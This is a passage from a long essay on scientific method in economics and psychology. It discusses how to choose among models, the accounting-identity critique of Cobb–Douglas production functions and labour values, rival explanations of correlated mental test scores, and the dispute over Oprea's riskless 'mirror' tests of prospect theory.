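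Rodrik accepts that the procedure may leave too many models, which is why he called the choice a craft. He quotes John Maynard Keynes, who thought very few people had the gift for choosing good models. But if so, we need some way to find out who they are.

Veit (2021), in *Model diversity and the embarrassment of riches*, thinks Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni have it backwards. Veit argues that scientists need many models because the world is complex, human minds are limited, and a model that serves one aim well will serve another badly. This would be true even if nobody could write down how to choose between models, and Veit calls the hope for a general rule "wishful thinking".

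Veit is probably right that no single rule could cover all of economics. But economists can answer the objection by writing down a rule for just one kind of decision before they know the result.

An economist studying price caps might decide to use the single-seller model whenever the largest firm has more than 40% of sales, and the competitive model otherwise. She then uses this rule to predict whether supply will rise or fall under each of the next 20 caps. Someone tossing a coin would get about ten right, and would get 16 or more right less than once in a hundred attempts, so 16 correct predictions would be good evidence for the rule. If she gets only 11 right, the rule has failed, even if the other model would have been correct in the remaining nine cases. She should also compare her record with that of a colleague who always uses the competitive model. If he also gets 16 right, her rule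 predicts no better than the competitive model alone.

Economists can also record where each model fails, much as climate scientists do. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper on the evaluation of one generation of climate models, describes how scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. A record for price caps might show that the single-seller model works well for medicines but badly for rents, and economists would then stop using it for rents.

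Modellers may redraw the boundaries of a model's purpose after every failure. The model works for rents except in university towns, then except in university towns with rising populations, until it covers only the cases it got right. Parker thinks a model is unlikely to be adequate for a type of use by luck, but only if the type includes more than a few cases. An exception added after a failure is therefore a new hypothesis, which must be tested on new cases. Max Albert's robustness test can help modellers choose which exceptions to try.

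With a rule for choosing models and a record of the results, economists can refute the claim that they know how to choose, and they can rule out a model for a given purpose. They still can't refute the whole collection, because it is a set of tools rather than a claim. This does no harm as long as nobody treats the collection's successes as evidence for the particular model they are using.

### What policy-makers need to be true

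Realists object that talk of purposes only postpones the question of truth. In one of Mäki's examples, a university wants a rough prediction of how a change in tuition fees will affect enrolment, and a model succeeds if it delivers one. In another, legislators want to know about feedback effects that everyone has overlooked in the market for pollution rights, and a model must resemble part of the market's causal structure to tell them. Mäki is also puzzled that Rodrik gives policy advice while denying that social scientists should claim to predict. Anyone who says "if you want X, do Z" must have some confidence that X will follow from Z.

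Parker can accept all of this, since a purpose may require truth about causes. They could still disagree about how much of it a given policy needs. Even the university has to be right that raising fees causes enrolment to change, not just that the two moved together in the past. But it may not need to know why students stay away if it has raised fees by similar amounts before and its applicants have not changed much.

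If the university plans to double its fees, it has no similar cases to learn from, so it has to examine the model's assumptions, as Hausman advised. That can be enough to settle whether the model is adequate. Parker mentions climate models that leave out the ocean's internal movements. Even without comparing such a model with data, we know it can't show how those movements will change as the planet warms. Similarly, a model of enrolment that leaves out students' ability to borrow is a poor guide to what happens when fees exceed what most families have saved.

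A small change of policy can change what an official needs to know. A government that subsidises flood insurance has to know how many more households will buy it when the premium falls, and past price changes may be a good enough guide. Suppose it instead sends out leaflets that describe the risk of a flood as "a 26% chance over thirty years" rather than "a 1% chance each year". These are the same risk, so expected utility theory implies that nobody who already understood it will change their mind. Whether that is right depends on how people interpret probabilities, so the official now needs to know something about how people think, even though she still only wants to predict demand.

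## Whether a close fit shows that the modelled structure exists

An official who needs to know how people think will probably start with the model that best fits their past choices. How much she learns from the fit depends on whether the model would have fitted just as well if people thought differently. Several models matched the woman's answers about two gambles exactly. Two answers are very little data, but the same problem persists in national accounts and mental test scores, which economists and psychologists have been collecting for about a century.

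### From the accounts to a production function

The best-known production function is the one that Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted to data on American manufacturing in 1928:

Q = A × L^a × K^(1−a)

Q is output, L is labour, K is capital, and A rises as technology improves. If a is 0.7, employing 1% more labour with the same capital raises output by about 0.7%. According to the standard theory, employers in a competitive market pay workers what the last one hired adds to output, so wages should make up 70% of income. Douglas's estimates of a were close to labour's actual share of income. In 1976 he wrote that this strengthened the competitive theory of wages and profits and "disproves the Marxian" theory.

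Felipe and McCombie (2025), in *The Aggregate Production Function*, restate an older objection, that the agreement comes from bookkeeping. Nobody can add up a country's loaves, haircuts and forklift trucks, so economists measure output and capital in money, at constant prices. Output here means value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials, and in the accounts all of it goes to either wages or profits:

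Q = wL + rK

where w is the average wage and r is the profit on each dollar of capital. This is an identity, an equation that is true by definition, because profits are whatever remains after wages.

Now write a for labour's share of output, wL/Q. Capital's share, rK/Q, is then 1 − a, and rearranging the two shares gives

L = aQ/w  and  K = (1−a)Q/r

Raise the first equation to the power a and the second to the power 1−a, and multiply them together. Since Q^a × Q^(1−a) is just Q, the result is

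L^a × K^(1−a) = Q × a^a × (1−a)^(1−a) / (w^a × r^(1−a))

Solving for Q gives

Q = B × w^a × r^(1−a) × L^a × K^(1−a),  with B = a^(−a) × (1−a)^(−(1−a))

These steps assume nothing about technology or competition. If labour's share is constant from year to year, a and B are too, and the accounts take the form of the Cobb–Douglas function, with B × w^a × r^(1−a) in place of A.

Take an economy with 100 workers, a wage of 0.7, capital of 300 and a profit rate of 0.1. Wages come to 70 and profits to 30, so Q is 100, a is 0.7 and B is 1.842. The formula gives

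1.842 × 0.7^0.7 × 0.1^0.3 × 100^0.7 × 300^0.3 = 1.842 × 0.779 × 0.501 × 25.12 × 5.535 = 100

apart from rounding. The first three numbers multiply to 0.719, which an economist fitting a Cobb–Douglas function would call the level of technology. If wages then rise by 2% a year while the profit rate and labour's share stay the same, this number grows by about 1.4% a year, and she would call that technical progress. Better technology may well be why wages rose, but the equation holds whatever the reason.

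The Cobb–Douglas function can fit closely even if labour's share is not constant. Suppose the wage and the profit rate stay at 0.7 and 0.1 while capital per worker doubles from 3 to 6. Output per worker in the accounts rises from 1 to 1.3, and labour's share falls from 70% to 54%. With labour's exponent a still at 0.7, the function gives 1.23, only about 5% too low. Samuelson found something similar as a student when he fitted a multiple of labour plus a multiple of capital to Cobb and Douglas's data. He got a correlation of 0.97, the same as Douglas had got with the curved function.

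When shares do change a lot, economists can use more flexible production functions, but the accounts may also explain why these fit well. One study of Australian manufacturing used such a function to estimate how fast the "efficiency" of labour and capital had grown. Felipe and McCombie compare these estimates with growth in the real wage and the profit rate. Estimated labour efficiency grew by 3.78% a year and the real wage by 3.76%, while estimated capital efficiency and the profit rate both grew by 0.78%.

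### Data that spell HUMBUG

In 1957 Robert Solow published a method for separating growth due to extra capital from growth due to better technology. For each year he took the growth in output per worker, subtracted capital's share of income times the growth in capital per worker, and attributed the rest to technical change. He then divided output per worker by his index of technology and plotted the result against capital per worker. The points lay almost exactly on a Cobb–Douglas curve with a capital exponent of 0.353, close to capital's average share of about 0.35.

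Anwar Shaikh replied in 1974 that any data with constant shares would do the same. He invented an economy in which the plot of output per worker against capital per worker spells the word HUMBUG, and gave it the profit shares from Solow's American data. *Laws of production and laws of algebra*, a longer version of the 1974 note, includes the figures. In the first three years capital per worker stays at 2.00 while output per worker falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and then 0.60, which draws the left upright of the H. Solow's method attributes the whole fall to technology, so its index of technology drops from 1 to 0.875 and then 0.75. Dividing output per worker by the index gives 0.80 in all three years, so the points that formed the upright now coincide.

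Shaikh made up data on output and capital per worker that spell "HUMBUG" when plotted. With some points left out and the rest adjusted for technical change by Solow's method, the data lie close to a Cobb–Douglas curve with an exponent of 0.34 and an R² of 0.993. Shaikh had already derived that exponent algebraically.

In an unfriendly one-page reply, Solow wrote that his method was "in no sense" a test of aggregate production functions. It was a way to interpret the data on the assumption that such a function existed and that competition set wages and profits. He added that if the shares were constant, the method ought to give an exact Cobb–Douglas function. In *Response to Scott Moss*, a post to online discussion groups, Auld (2000) calls this reply devastating. Another participant quoted the same passage to argue that Solow and Shaikh agreed in substance.

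Solow and his critics agreed that if a method assumes a production function, a good fit can't be evidence that one exists. Solow had already conceded in 1957 that the match between a factor's exponent and its share of income confirmed nothing about how competition sets wages. Others were less careful. *Aggregate Production Functions and the Accounting Identity Critique* (Felipe and McCombie 2013) quotes a recent textbook that proposes to "test our conjecture empirically" and then takes the near-constancy of labour's share as the test.

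Solow also answered Shaikh statistically. He refitted the Cobb–Douglas function to Shaikh's figures, assuming that technology improved at a steady rate instead of calculating it from the data. R² fell to 0.005. This shows that constant shares don't guarantee a close fit when the economist has to say in advance how technology changes.

But Solow did not report the same calculation for his American data. Felipe and McCombie ran it and got an R² of 0.97, with an exponent on capital of −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The steady trend accounted for nearly all of the fit, and capital, which was supposed to explain a good part of growth, had no detectable effect. They add that economists can always recover the Cobb–Douglas function by letting technology follow a more complicated path, as long as it is close to the weighted growth of wages and the profit rate. That is true, but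 an economist who tries different paths until the exponent looks right learns about the accounts and very little about how factories produce goods.

The label "technical change" matters because people quote the amounts attributed to it. Solow found that output per hour had doubled, and he attributed 87.5% of the increase to technical change and only 12.5% to extra capital. Felipe and McCombie point out that if capital grows as fast as output, the share the method assigns to technical change must equal labour's share, or roughly three-quarters. They say this follows from the accounting identity alone, which goes slightly too far, because the result also depends on capital and output growing at similar rates, a fact about economies that the identity doesn't imply.

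### Economies with no aggregate technology

Franklin Fisher showed in the 1960s that the production functions of individual firms can be combined into a single production function for the whole economy only under conditions that no real economy comes close to meeting. In 1971 he simulated about a thousand small economies that he had designed to violate these conditions. Each had two, four or eight firms, and each firm had its own Cobb–Douglas function and its own type of machine, which no other firm could use. Workers moved between firms until every firm paid the same wage.

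These economies had no aggregate production function, but when Fisher fitted one, it predicted wages well as long as labour's share happened to be roughly constant. He concluded that a constant labour share makes an aggregate Cobb–Douglas function appear to work, whereas economists had thought that the function keeps the share constant.

Fredholm (2009), in *Production Functions Behaving Badly*, rebuilt the simulations, 990 in all, and recorded how closely the function fitted output as well as wages. The correlation for output was above 0.90 in 98% of the economies and above 0.99 in 85%. It did not seem to fall as labour's share became less steady, although the wage predictions got much worse. Fredholm sorted the wage errors into ten bands by size. Of the 502 economies with the steadiest labour shares, 412 had errors in the two smallest bands. None of the 79 with the least steady shares did,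 and 46 of them had errors in the largest band.

On these figures, a close fit to output is very weak evidence that an aggregate technology exists. Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that a country has an aggregate Cobb–Douglas technology and that it resembles one of Fisher's economies. If the technology exists, a correlation above 0.90 is practically certain. If the country resembles one of Fisher's economies, the chance of such a correlation is still 98%. Finding one therefore multiplies the odds that the technology exists by 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and should raise her confidence from 50% to 50.5%. Real countries may differ from Fisher's economies, but she could treat the fit as stronger evidence only if she had reason to think that those differences make a close fit less likely.

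### Counting widgets

Solow made a better argument in 1987. He considered a workshop that makes one kind of widget with one kind of machine, so that we can count everything. Its revenue goes to workers and the owners of the machines, so its accounts also satisfy an identity, and Shaikh's algebra applies "word for word". Yet nobody would conclude that the workshop has no technology. Solow thought that an argument that can be used against any production function must be wrong.

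He was right that the accounting identity is no evidence against a production function, since the accounts balance whether or not there is one. But if an economist has only the numbers of widgets, workers and machines, no accounting identity connects them. A Cobb–Douglas function may fit them badly, so she can learn something if it fits well. The identity applies once she replaces the numbers of widgets and machines with their value in money.

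Felipe and McCombie simulated ten firms whose physical output followed a Cobb–Douglas function, with exponents of 0.25 on labour and 0.75 on capital. Each firm set its price by adding a third to its labour cost per widget. A firm with a wage bill of 75 therefore had sales of 100 and a profit of 25, however many widgets it made. They valued its capital at 250, so that the profit was a 10% return. When they fitted the function to the monetary values, with a little random error added, the exponents came out the wrong way round, as 0.75 and 0.25, with an R² of 0.999. They then replaced the physical data with random numbers, so that there was no production function. The fit to the monetary values was again very good, with the same exponents.

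The money values in the simulation fit by construction, so the fit isn't evidence of how real firms set prices. The simulation does show that an exponent of 0.75 on labour, estimated from money values, is compatible with a physical exponent of 0.25 or with no physical exponent.

A defender of the production function can still ask why labour's share is so steady, since the accounts would also balance if it swung between 40% and 80% from one decade to the next. In Solow's data capital's share stayed between 31% and 40% for four decades, and a Cobb–Douglas technology with competitive markets would explain that. When wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, firms with this technology use 10% more machines per worker, so the shares don't change. But a constant mark-up also explains the steadiness. If firms always add a third to their labour costs, labour's share of value added stays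 at 75% even if no firm can substitute a machine for a worker.

These explanations make different predictions about data other than the shares. An economist could count the machines in a few hundred bakeries before and after a rise in the minimum wage, to see whether machines per worker increase by as much as the technology implies. She could also look at an industry that has just opened to foreign competition. If mark-ups there fall from a third to a quarter, labour's share should rise from 75% to 80%, even if the ovens and recipes stay the same.

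Engineers have estimated production functions from physical quantities, but only for narrow processes such as ploughing, woodworking and moving oil. Felipe and McCombie estimate that about 80% of a modern economy's output has no physical measure. Even a complete set of such studies would describe the technology of particular processes, but would not solve Fisher's problem of adding them up.

The growth economist Jonathan Temple accepts much of this. In *Aggregate Production Functions and Growth Economics*, Temple (2006) grants that aggregate production functions exist only in unlikely special cases and looks for ways to study growth without them, but he defends growth theory as a set of "parables". Felipe and McCombie objected that he had understated the importance of the identity. In *Aggregate production functions, growth economics, and the part-time tyranny of the identity*, Temple (2010)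 answered that the problem was real and deserved to be better known, but that they had sometimes exaggerated its scope. Felipe and McCombie replied that the critique applies "full time".

The two sides of this quarrel are partly arguing about different claims. The identity always holds, but it produces a close fit with the expected exponents only when wages and profit rates follow suitable paths, as Solow's experiment with the steady trend showed. A bad fit to money values is also weak evidence about technology, because it may only mean that wages and the profit rate did not follow the path the economist assumed. These problems don't undermine a parable about growth, since it isn't meant to describe a particular country, but a parable is not enough for a government that wants to know how much another $10 billion of investment would add to output.

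### The same objection to labour values

Shaikh is also a prominent defender of the labour theory of value, which holds that the prices of goods are proportional to the labour needed to make them. He tested it on American data by comparing estimates of the labour value each sector of the economy produces with that sector's sales, and the two were very close. Sabatino (2026), in *Humbug Labor Values*, argues that this test has the same defect Shaikh found in Solow's work.

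Shaikh starts from the fact that the price of a good covers wages, profit and materials. The price of the materials covers the wages, profit and materials of their suppliers, and so on back through the economy. Adding up all the wages and all the profits along the chain gives

price = total wages + total profits = total wages × (1 + total profits / total wages)

This is another identity. If total profits were half of total wages in every sector, prices would be exactly 1.5 times total wages, and the correlation would be perfect. Shaikh's labour values come from these wage totals, so he was comparing prices with the wages included in them.

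Sabatino, who studied with Shaikh, reproduced his result and then applied the method to three sets of meaningless data. For the first, Sabatino shuffled the real figures for sales, value added and pay between sectors. In the shuffled data, workers in amusements and gambling earned an average of $1.4 million a year, federal employees earned $3,000, and the film industry spent most of its money on waste management. The second set consisted of random numbers, with wages set at a tiny fraction of income. For the third, Sabatino used enormous numbers to spell HUMBUG across the table of what sectors buy from one another. All three sets still had to satisfy the accounting rules, and labour values and sales were closely related in each.

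The method calculates a sector's labour value by multiplying its sales by a factor that reflects wages along the supply chain. Sectors differ greatly in size, and this alone produces much of the correlation between sales and labour value. Suppose three sectors have sales of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1,000 billion, and their factors are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Their labour values are $9 billion, $50 billion and $700 billion, which rise with sales even though the factors do not.

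Shaikh could answer, as Solow's defenders did, that the ratio of profits to wages need not be similar across sectors, so its similarity needs an explanation. Sabatino's explanation is that workers and investors move to wherever pay and profits are higher, which requires no labour theory of value. A proper test would measure labour in hours, without using wages, and compare it with the price of a single good, so that the size of a sector doesn't matter. But Marx counted an hour of skilled work as several hours of simple work, and researchers usually take the conversion rate from wages. Sabatino concludes that labour values are unobservable. That may be too strong, because someone could set the conversion rate by years of training before looking at any prices. A defender of the theory would then have to accept the result if the prices didn't match.

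### One general ability or several causes

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, whether the tests are of words, numbers, memory or puzzles. Psychologists have found this repeatedly since Charles Spearman reported it in 1904. No accounting rule forces the results to agree, and people with large vocabularies could have turned out to be worse than average at arithmetic. To explain the pattern, Spearman proposed that one general ability, now known as g, contributes to every test, and that each test also draws on its own specific ability.

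A small example with four tests shows how this works. Suppose that each person's score on a test is

score = g + specific ability

and that g and the specific abilities are unrelated. Variance measures how much people differ in something. If g has a variance of 1 and each specific ability a variance of 2, each score has a variance of 3. Any two tests share only g, so the correlation between them is 1/3.

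In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations like Spearman's could arise without a general ability. He made up test scores by throwing dice, and let different tests share some of the throws. The same can be done here with six independent causes, each with a variance of 1, where a score is the sum of three of them:

| Test | Causes that contribute to the score |
|---|---|
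| Vocabulary | 1, 2, 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1, 4, 5 |
| Memory | 2, 4, 6 |
| Puzzles | 3, 5, 6 |

Each score again has a variance of 3. Any two tests share exactly one cause, so every correlation is again 1/3, although no cause contributes to more than two tests.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities that are unrelated at first help one another to grow. A child who knows more words understands more of an arithmetic lesson, for example, and practice with arithmetic may help her with puzzles. Their model follows this growth over time, with equations borrowed from ecology. In a simplified version, each ability ends up at

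final level = own potential + 0.118 × (sum of the other three final levels)

where people's potentials for the four abilities are unrelated and vary equally. Working out the four final levels together gives a correlation of 1/3 between every pair.

Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work, therefore gives the same result in all three cases, a single factor that correlates 0.58 with each test and accounts for all the correlations between the tests. Spearman also had a stricter check. If a single factor is responsible, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 times that between tests 3 and 4 should equal the correlation between tests 1 and 3 times that between tests 2 and 4. Here both products are 1/9, whichever mechanism produced the scores.

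The overlaps do not have to be as neat as those in the table to produce correlations that fit Spearman's model. If there are 100 causes and each test draws on some of them at random, a test that uses 36 and a test that uses 64 will share about 23 on average, and the correlation between them will be 23/√(36 × 64), or 0.48. Spearman's model gives the same number if g correlates 0.6 with one test and 0.8 with the other, since 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations, because random overlaps produce the correlations expected from a general ability however many tests there are.

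This is a different failing from the one in the national accounts. Positive correlations are a real discovery about people, and they rule out the idea that mental abilities are completely unrelated. They just don't tell us which of the remaining mechanisms is at work. A school that uses test scores to predict exam results can ignore the question. A school that is thinking of paying for a vocabulary programme because it hopes to improve children's reasoning can't, because the mechanisms differ in what happens when someone changes one of the causes:

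| Mechanism | Cause raised by 1 | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Memory | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | g | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| General ability | Specific ability for vocabulary | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping causes | Cause 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual reinforcement | Potential for vocabulary | +1.06 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The best evidence would come from an experiment. Researchers could choose at random which children get the vocabulary programme, then give all the children every test for several years afterwards. If vocabulary improves a lot and nothing else does, the abilities don't reinforce each other as strongly as assumed here. A general ability would still be possible, since the programme might have improved only the specific ability. Overlapping causes would still be possible only if some causes affect a single test. If arithmetic improves but memory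 and puzzles don't, that favours overlapping causes. Improvement in all the other tests would be harder to interpret, but its timing would help, because a rise in g should affect every test at once, while gains that spread from one ability to another should take time.

Studies without random assignment have produced mixed evidence. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* (2017), they reported that people with better vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and that people who reasoned better at the start gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism, unlike a fixed general ability, predicts this pattern, but a good school or a bookish family could also have produced it by helping the same people with both.

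Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary asked in 2015 whether education improves general ability (g) or particular skills. They used data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten different tests at about 70. Among people with similar scores at 11, those with more schooling did better at 70, but only on some of the tests. The best-fitting model linked education directly to particular skills and not to g. If abilities reinforced one another strongly, almost sixty years should have been long enough for the gains to spread to the other skills. But these people or their parents chose how long they stayed at school, so schooling may not have caused the differences.

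A believer in g also needs evidence for it apart from the test scores. The equivalent of the chemists' checks on copper would be a property of the brain that researchers can measure without giving a test. A change in that property would raise all the scores, most of all on the tests that correlate most strongly with g.

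## What the fitted curves of prospect theory describe

Probability weighting is easier to test than general ability, because researchers can take the probabilities out of a task, whereas nobody can take general ability out of schoolchildren to see whether their test scores still correlate. If the fitted curve describes how people treat probabilities, it should disappear when they do a task without any. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) reports such a test, in which the curve remained. Other researchers have since disputed what Oprea's subjects understood, what prospect theory was meant to describe, and whether governments should respect or correct choices that follow the curve.

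### The 1992 estimates

Economists who need numbers for prospect theory often take them from the paper that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. Their subjects were 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money until the two researchers could work out a certainty equivalent for each gamble. The formula for the weights has one parameter, γ:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

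If γ is 1, w(p) equals p. Somewhat lower values of γ give small probabilities more weight than their stated size and large probabilities less.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted their equations to each student separately and published the median of each parameter. The exponent for money was 0.88 for both gains and losses. Losses counted 2.25 times as much as equal gains, a tendency known as loss aversion. The value of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

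These numbers give a weight of 0.19 to a 10% chance of winning and 0.71 to a 90% chance. Someone who matched all the medians would value a 10% chance of winning $25 at $3.70, above its average winnings of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $17, well below its average of $22.50. Her attitude to risk would reverse for losses. She would pay more than $2.50 to escape a 10% chance of losing $25, but would rather gamble than pay $22.50 to escape a 90% chance. Tversky and Kahneman called these four tendencies the fourfold pattern.

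### Whom a median describes

There may be no person whose exponent and γ both equal the medians. For example, if Ann has an exponent of 0.88 and a γ of 0.9, Ben has 0.6 and 0.61, and Carla has 1 and 0.4, the medians are 0.88 and 0.61, but none of the three has both values.

Median answers can mislead in the same way. Suppose Ann and Ben overvalue an unlikely gain, Ben and Carla undervalue a likely gain, and Ann and Carla overpay to avoid an unlikely loss. The median answers show all three tendencies, although each person has only two.

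Researchers have to count people to find out how many a theory describes, as Tversky and Kahneman did in 1992 when they argued against expected utility theory. They tested independence, the principle that a choice between two gambles should not depend on an outcome they share. For example, if two bets both pay $25,000 if the Dow Jones index moves by a certain amount tomorrow, replacing that $25,000 with nothing in both bets should not change which one a person prefers. In two studies, 53% of a group of money managers and 46% of a group of Stanford students violated independence.

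Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang applied this standard to the new theory in *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*. They showed that at least half of the participants in the 1992 paper's own test of loss aversion violated prospect theory. If violations by about half the participants were a good reason to replace expected utility theory, they would also be a reason to replace prospect theory.

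It is also unclear what the theory rules out. Regenwetter and colleagues took eight of the 1992 gambles that carry a small chance of a loss and asked whether a person would rather gamble or pay the average loss. Of the 256 possible sets of answers, expected utility theory with a standard curve for losses allows only one, which is to gamble every time. The equations of prospect theory allow twelve, including always gambling and never gambling. The fourfold pattern implies that people will avoid these gambles, but someone who accepts all eight still fits the equations for some values of the parameters. A defender can therefore cite both people who always gamble and people who never do as evidence for the theory, while a critic can point out that most people do not match the published curve.

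Regenwetter and colleagues expect every theory of behaviour to have a limited scope, so they don't conclude that this one is worthless. They object that researchers use limits of scope to attack old theories but rarely state the limits of new ones. A median curve may work well for an insurer predicting the typical price a crowd will put on a gamble. But a bank that uses the same curve to advise Carla is assuming that it describes her, which the 1992 estimates don't show.

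### The same boxes without the risk

Oprea's gambles included the two that the woman in the earlier examples valued at $4 and $19. Subjects saw 100 boxes on a screen. In one task, ten boxes held $25 and the rest were empty. Under the lottery rule, the computer would open one box at random and pay its contents, which gave subjects a 10% chance of $25. Under the other rule, the computer would open all 100 boxes, add up the money and pay a hundredth of the total, which is $2.50 for certain. Oprea called this version a "deterministic mirror" of the lottery.

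A mirror involves no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot justify valuing this one at anything other than $2.50. If the woman had valued it at $4, an analyst who divided by $25 would have got the same "probability weight" of 0.16 as before, even though the task involved no probabilities.

Of Oprea's 673 subjects, 184 took part in the main experiment. Each valued twelve lotteries and the twelve matching mirrors, in random order, by choosing between the boxes and a rising sure amount on each line of a list. The average valuations followed the fourfold pattern in both cases, and the pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

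Loss aversion also appeared in the mirrors, at about 80% of its strength in lotteries. Half the boxes in these tasks held a loss and half held a gain. With a loss of $10 and a gain of $16, the mirror paid $3 for certain, yet many subjects preferred to take nothing until the gain was considerably larger than the loss.

The more strongly people showed these patterns in mirrors, the more strongly they tended to show them in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of subjects showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, though all of them should have if the patterns come only from attitudes to risk. Hasty and inconsistent subjects showed the patterns more strongly in both lotteries and mirrors.

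Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes, which arise because people find it hard to value something that comes in many pieces and so use shortcuts. Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the reason, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Changing how people were asked for valuations altered those valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. In a further experiment with university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker under both rules, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

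### Who understood the mirrors

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and blamed the results on a confusing experiment. Simonsohn summarised their case on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Subjects answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery before valuing the lotteries and four about a mirror before valuing the mirrors, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the remaining 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was at or very close to its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

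Some subjects even put a higher value on ten boxes of $25 than on ninety. Among Oprea's participants, 21% made this kind of error, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. The rate was 12.4% even among those who had answered all the questions correctly.

Some subjects may have taken the mirrors for lotteries. Simonsohn also gave a less obvious explanation, which is that careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern without any help from psychology. Suppose seven people in ten know exactly what each mirror is worth, and the other three pick a number at random between $0 and $25, which makes their average $12.50. The group's averages are then

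ten boxes: 0.7 × $2.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $5.50

ninety boxes: 0.7 × $22.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $19.50

An analyst who divides by $25 gets weights of 0.22 and 0.78. These look like points on a typical weighting curve, but nobody in the group has that curve. The median valuations are $2.50 and $22.50, because most people gave the right answer.

Careless answers could also produce the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since a person who answers at random in one task will probably do so in the other. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025), a post to a forum for decision theorists, includes a revised summary of the reanalysis that makes this claim explicitly.

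Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to train subjects, not to test them. Subjects had no reason to get them right first time, and they had to correct each mistake before going on. The error rate for mirrors fell by more than half over the questions about the payment rule. By the last of these, it was no higher than on a question unrelated to confusing the two rules. Oprea therefore thinks that the errors mostly reflect low effort.

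He also showed that the pattern disappeared only when he used medians. Even among subjects who made no errors, the average valuations of mirrors differed from their true values in the direction of prospect theory, and the correlation with lotteries was about as strong as before. Roughly three-quarters of all misvaluations, in mirrors and lotteries alike, went in that direction.

Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, defended the medians by arguing that a theory of behaviour is about people, not dollars. If everyone but one values a mirror correctly and the last person offers $1,000, the average is a poor measure of how people value mirrors. In Oprea's data, only about 3% of the error-free subjects gave a valuation close to the average for the mirror with ten boxes of $25. Simonsohn would rather report neither the average nor the median and count how many people behave as the theory predicts.

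The arithmetic above shows how both sides can be right about the numbers. An average can follow the curve while the median person makes no mistake. Oprea's three-quarters doesn't settle much either, because random answers also fall mostly on one side of the expected value. Someone who picks at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue the ten boxes nine times out of ten, because nine-tenths of that range lies above $2.50.

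Oprea accepts that random answers can produce the pattern, but in his *Reply to Data Colada* he says that mirrors were designed to measure this kind of behaviour. If people answer carelessly when the boxes are a mirror, they probably also do so when the boxes are a lottery, and economists have been reading their careless answers as tastes. This is a fair point about his own lotteries, but whether it holds for the experiments behind prospect theory depends on how careless those subjects were. Judging by the 3%, they seem to have been much less careless.

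One way to avoid the problem is to ask people for choices instead of valuations. If they choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the result towards an even split and can't be mistaken for a preference for either option. In an experiment of this kind by Wu, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. The support for prospect theory was incomplete, since only about half took the 10% lottery. Oprea's article, however, cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries.

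### A larger test with clearer instructions

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) used simple choices on a much larger scale, with over 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. It studied two patterns, neither quite the same as the one Oprea measured. The first is risk aversion over small stakes. Subjects chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average winnings in half of the tasks and $1 below in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take it in half of the tasks.

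The second pattern is the common ratio effect. Suppose a person prefers a sure $16 to a 50% chance of $30. Dividing both chances of winning by five gives her a choice between a 20% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this divides the worth of both options by five, so it can't change which is better. But many people switch to the chance of $30. The size of the effect is the percentage of people who take the safer option in the first kind of choice minus the percentage who do so in the second.

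Each option was a bag of coloured tickets. In the riskless versions, all the tickets in a bag paid the same sum, which subjects had to work out from a formula such as 0.5 × $30. A later experiment, with 1,200 people, followed Oprea's design more closely. The bags looked the same in the risky and riskless versions, but in the riskless one the subject received the total of all the tickets divided by 100. Half of these people saw a reminder with each riskless choice that it involved no risk.

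| Condition | Safe choices, risky | Common ratio effect, risky | "Safe" choices, riskless | "Common ratio effect", riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, no help | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Formulas, after writing down what each ticket pays | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Oprea's format, with reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |
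| Oprea's format, subjects with no quiz errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

In the first row, the riskless choices look much like the risky ones, as Oprea would expect. The resemblance mostly disappears once people understand that there is no risk, while the risky choices change little. When subjects wrote down what each ticket paid, they described about 12% of the riskless tasks as if they were risky. In those tasks the "safe" share was 71% and the "common ratio effect" was 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other riskless tasks.

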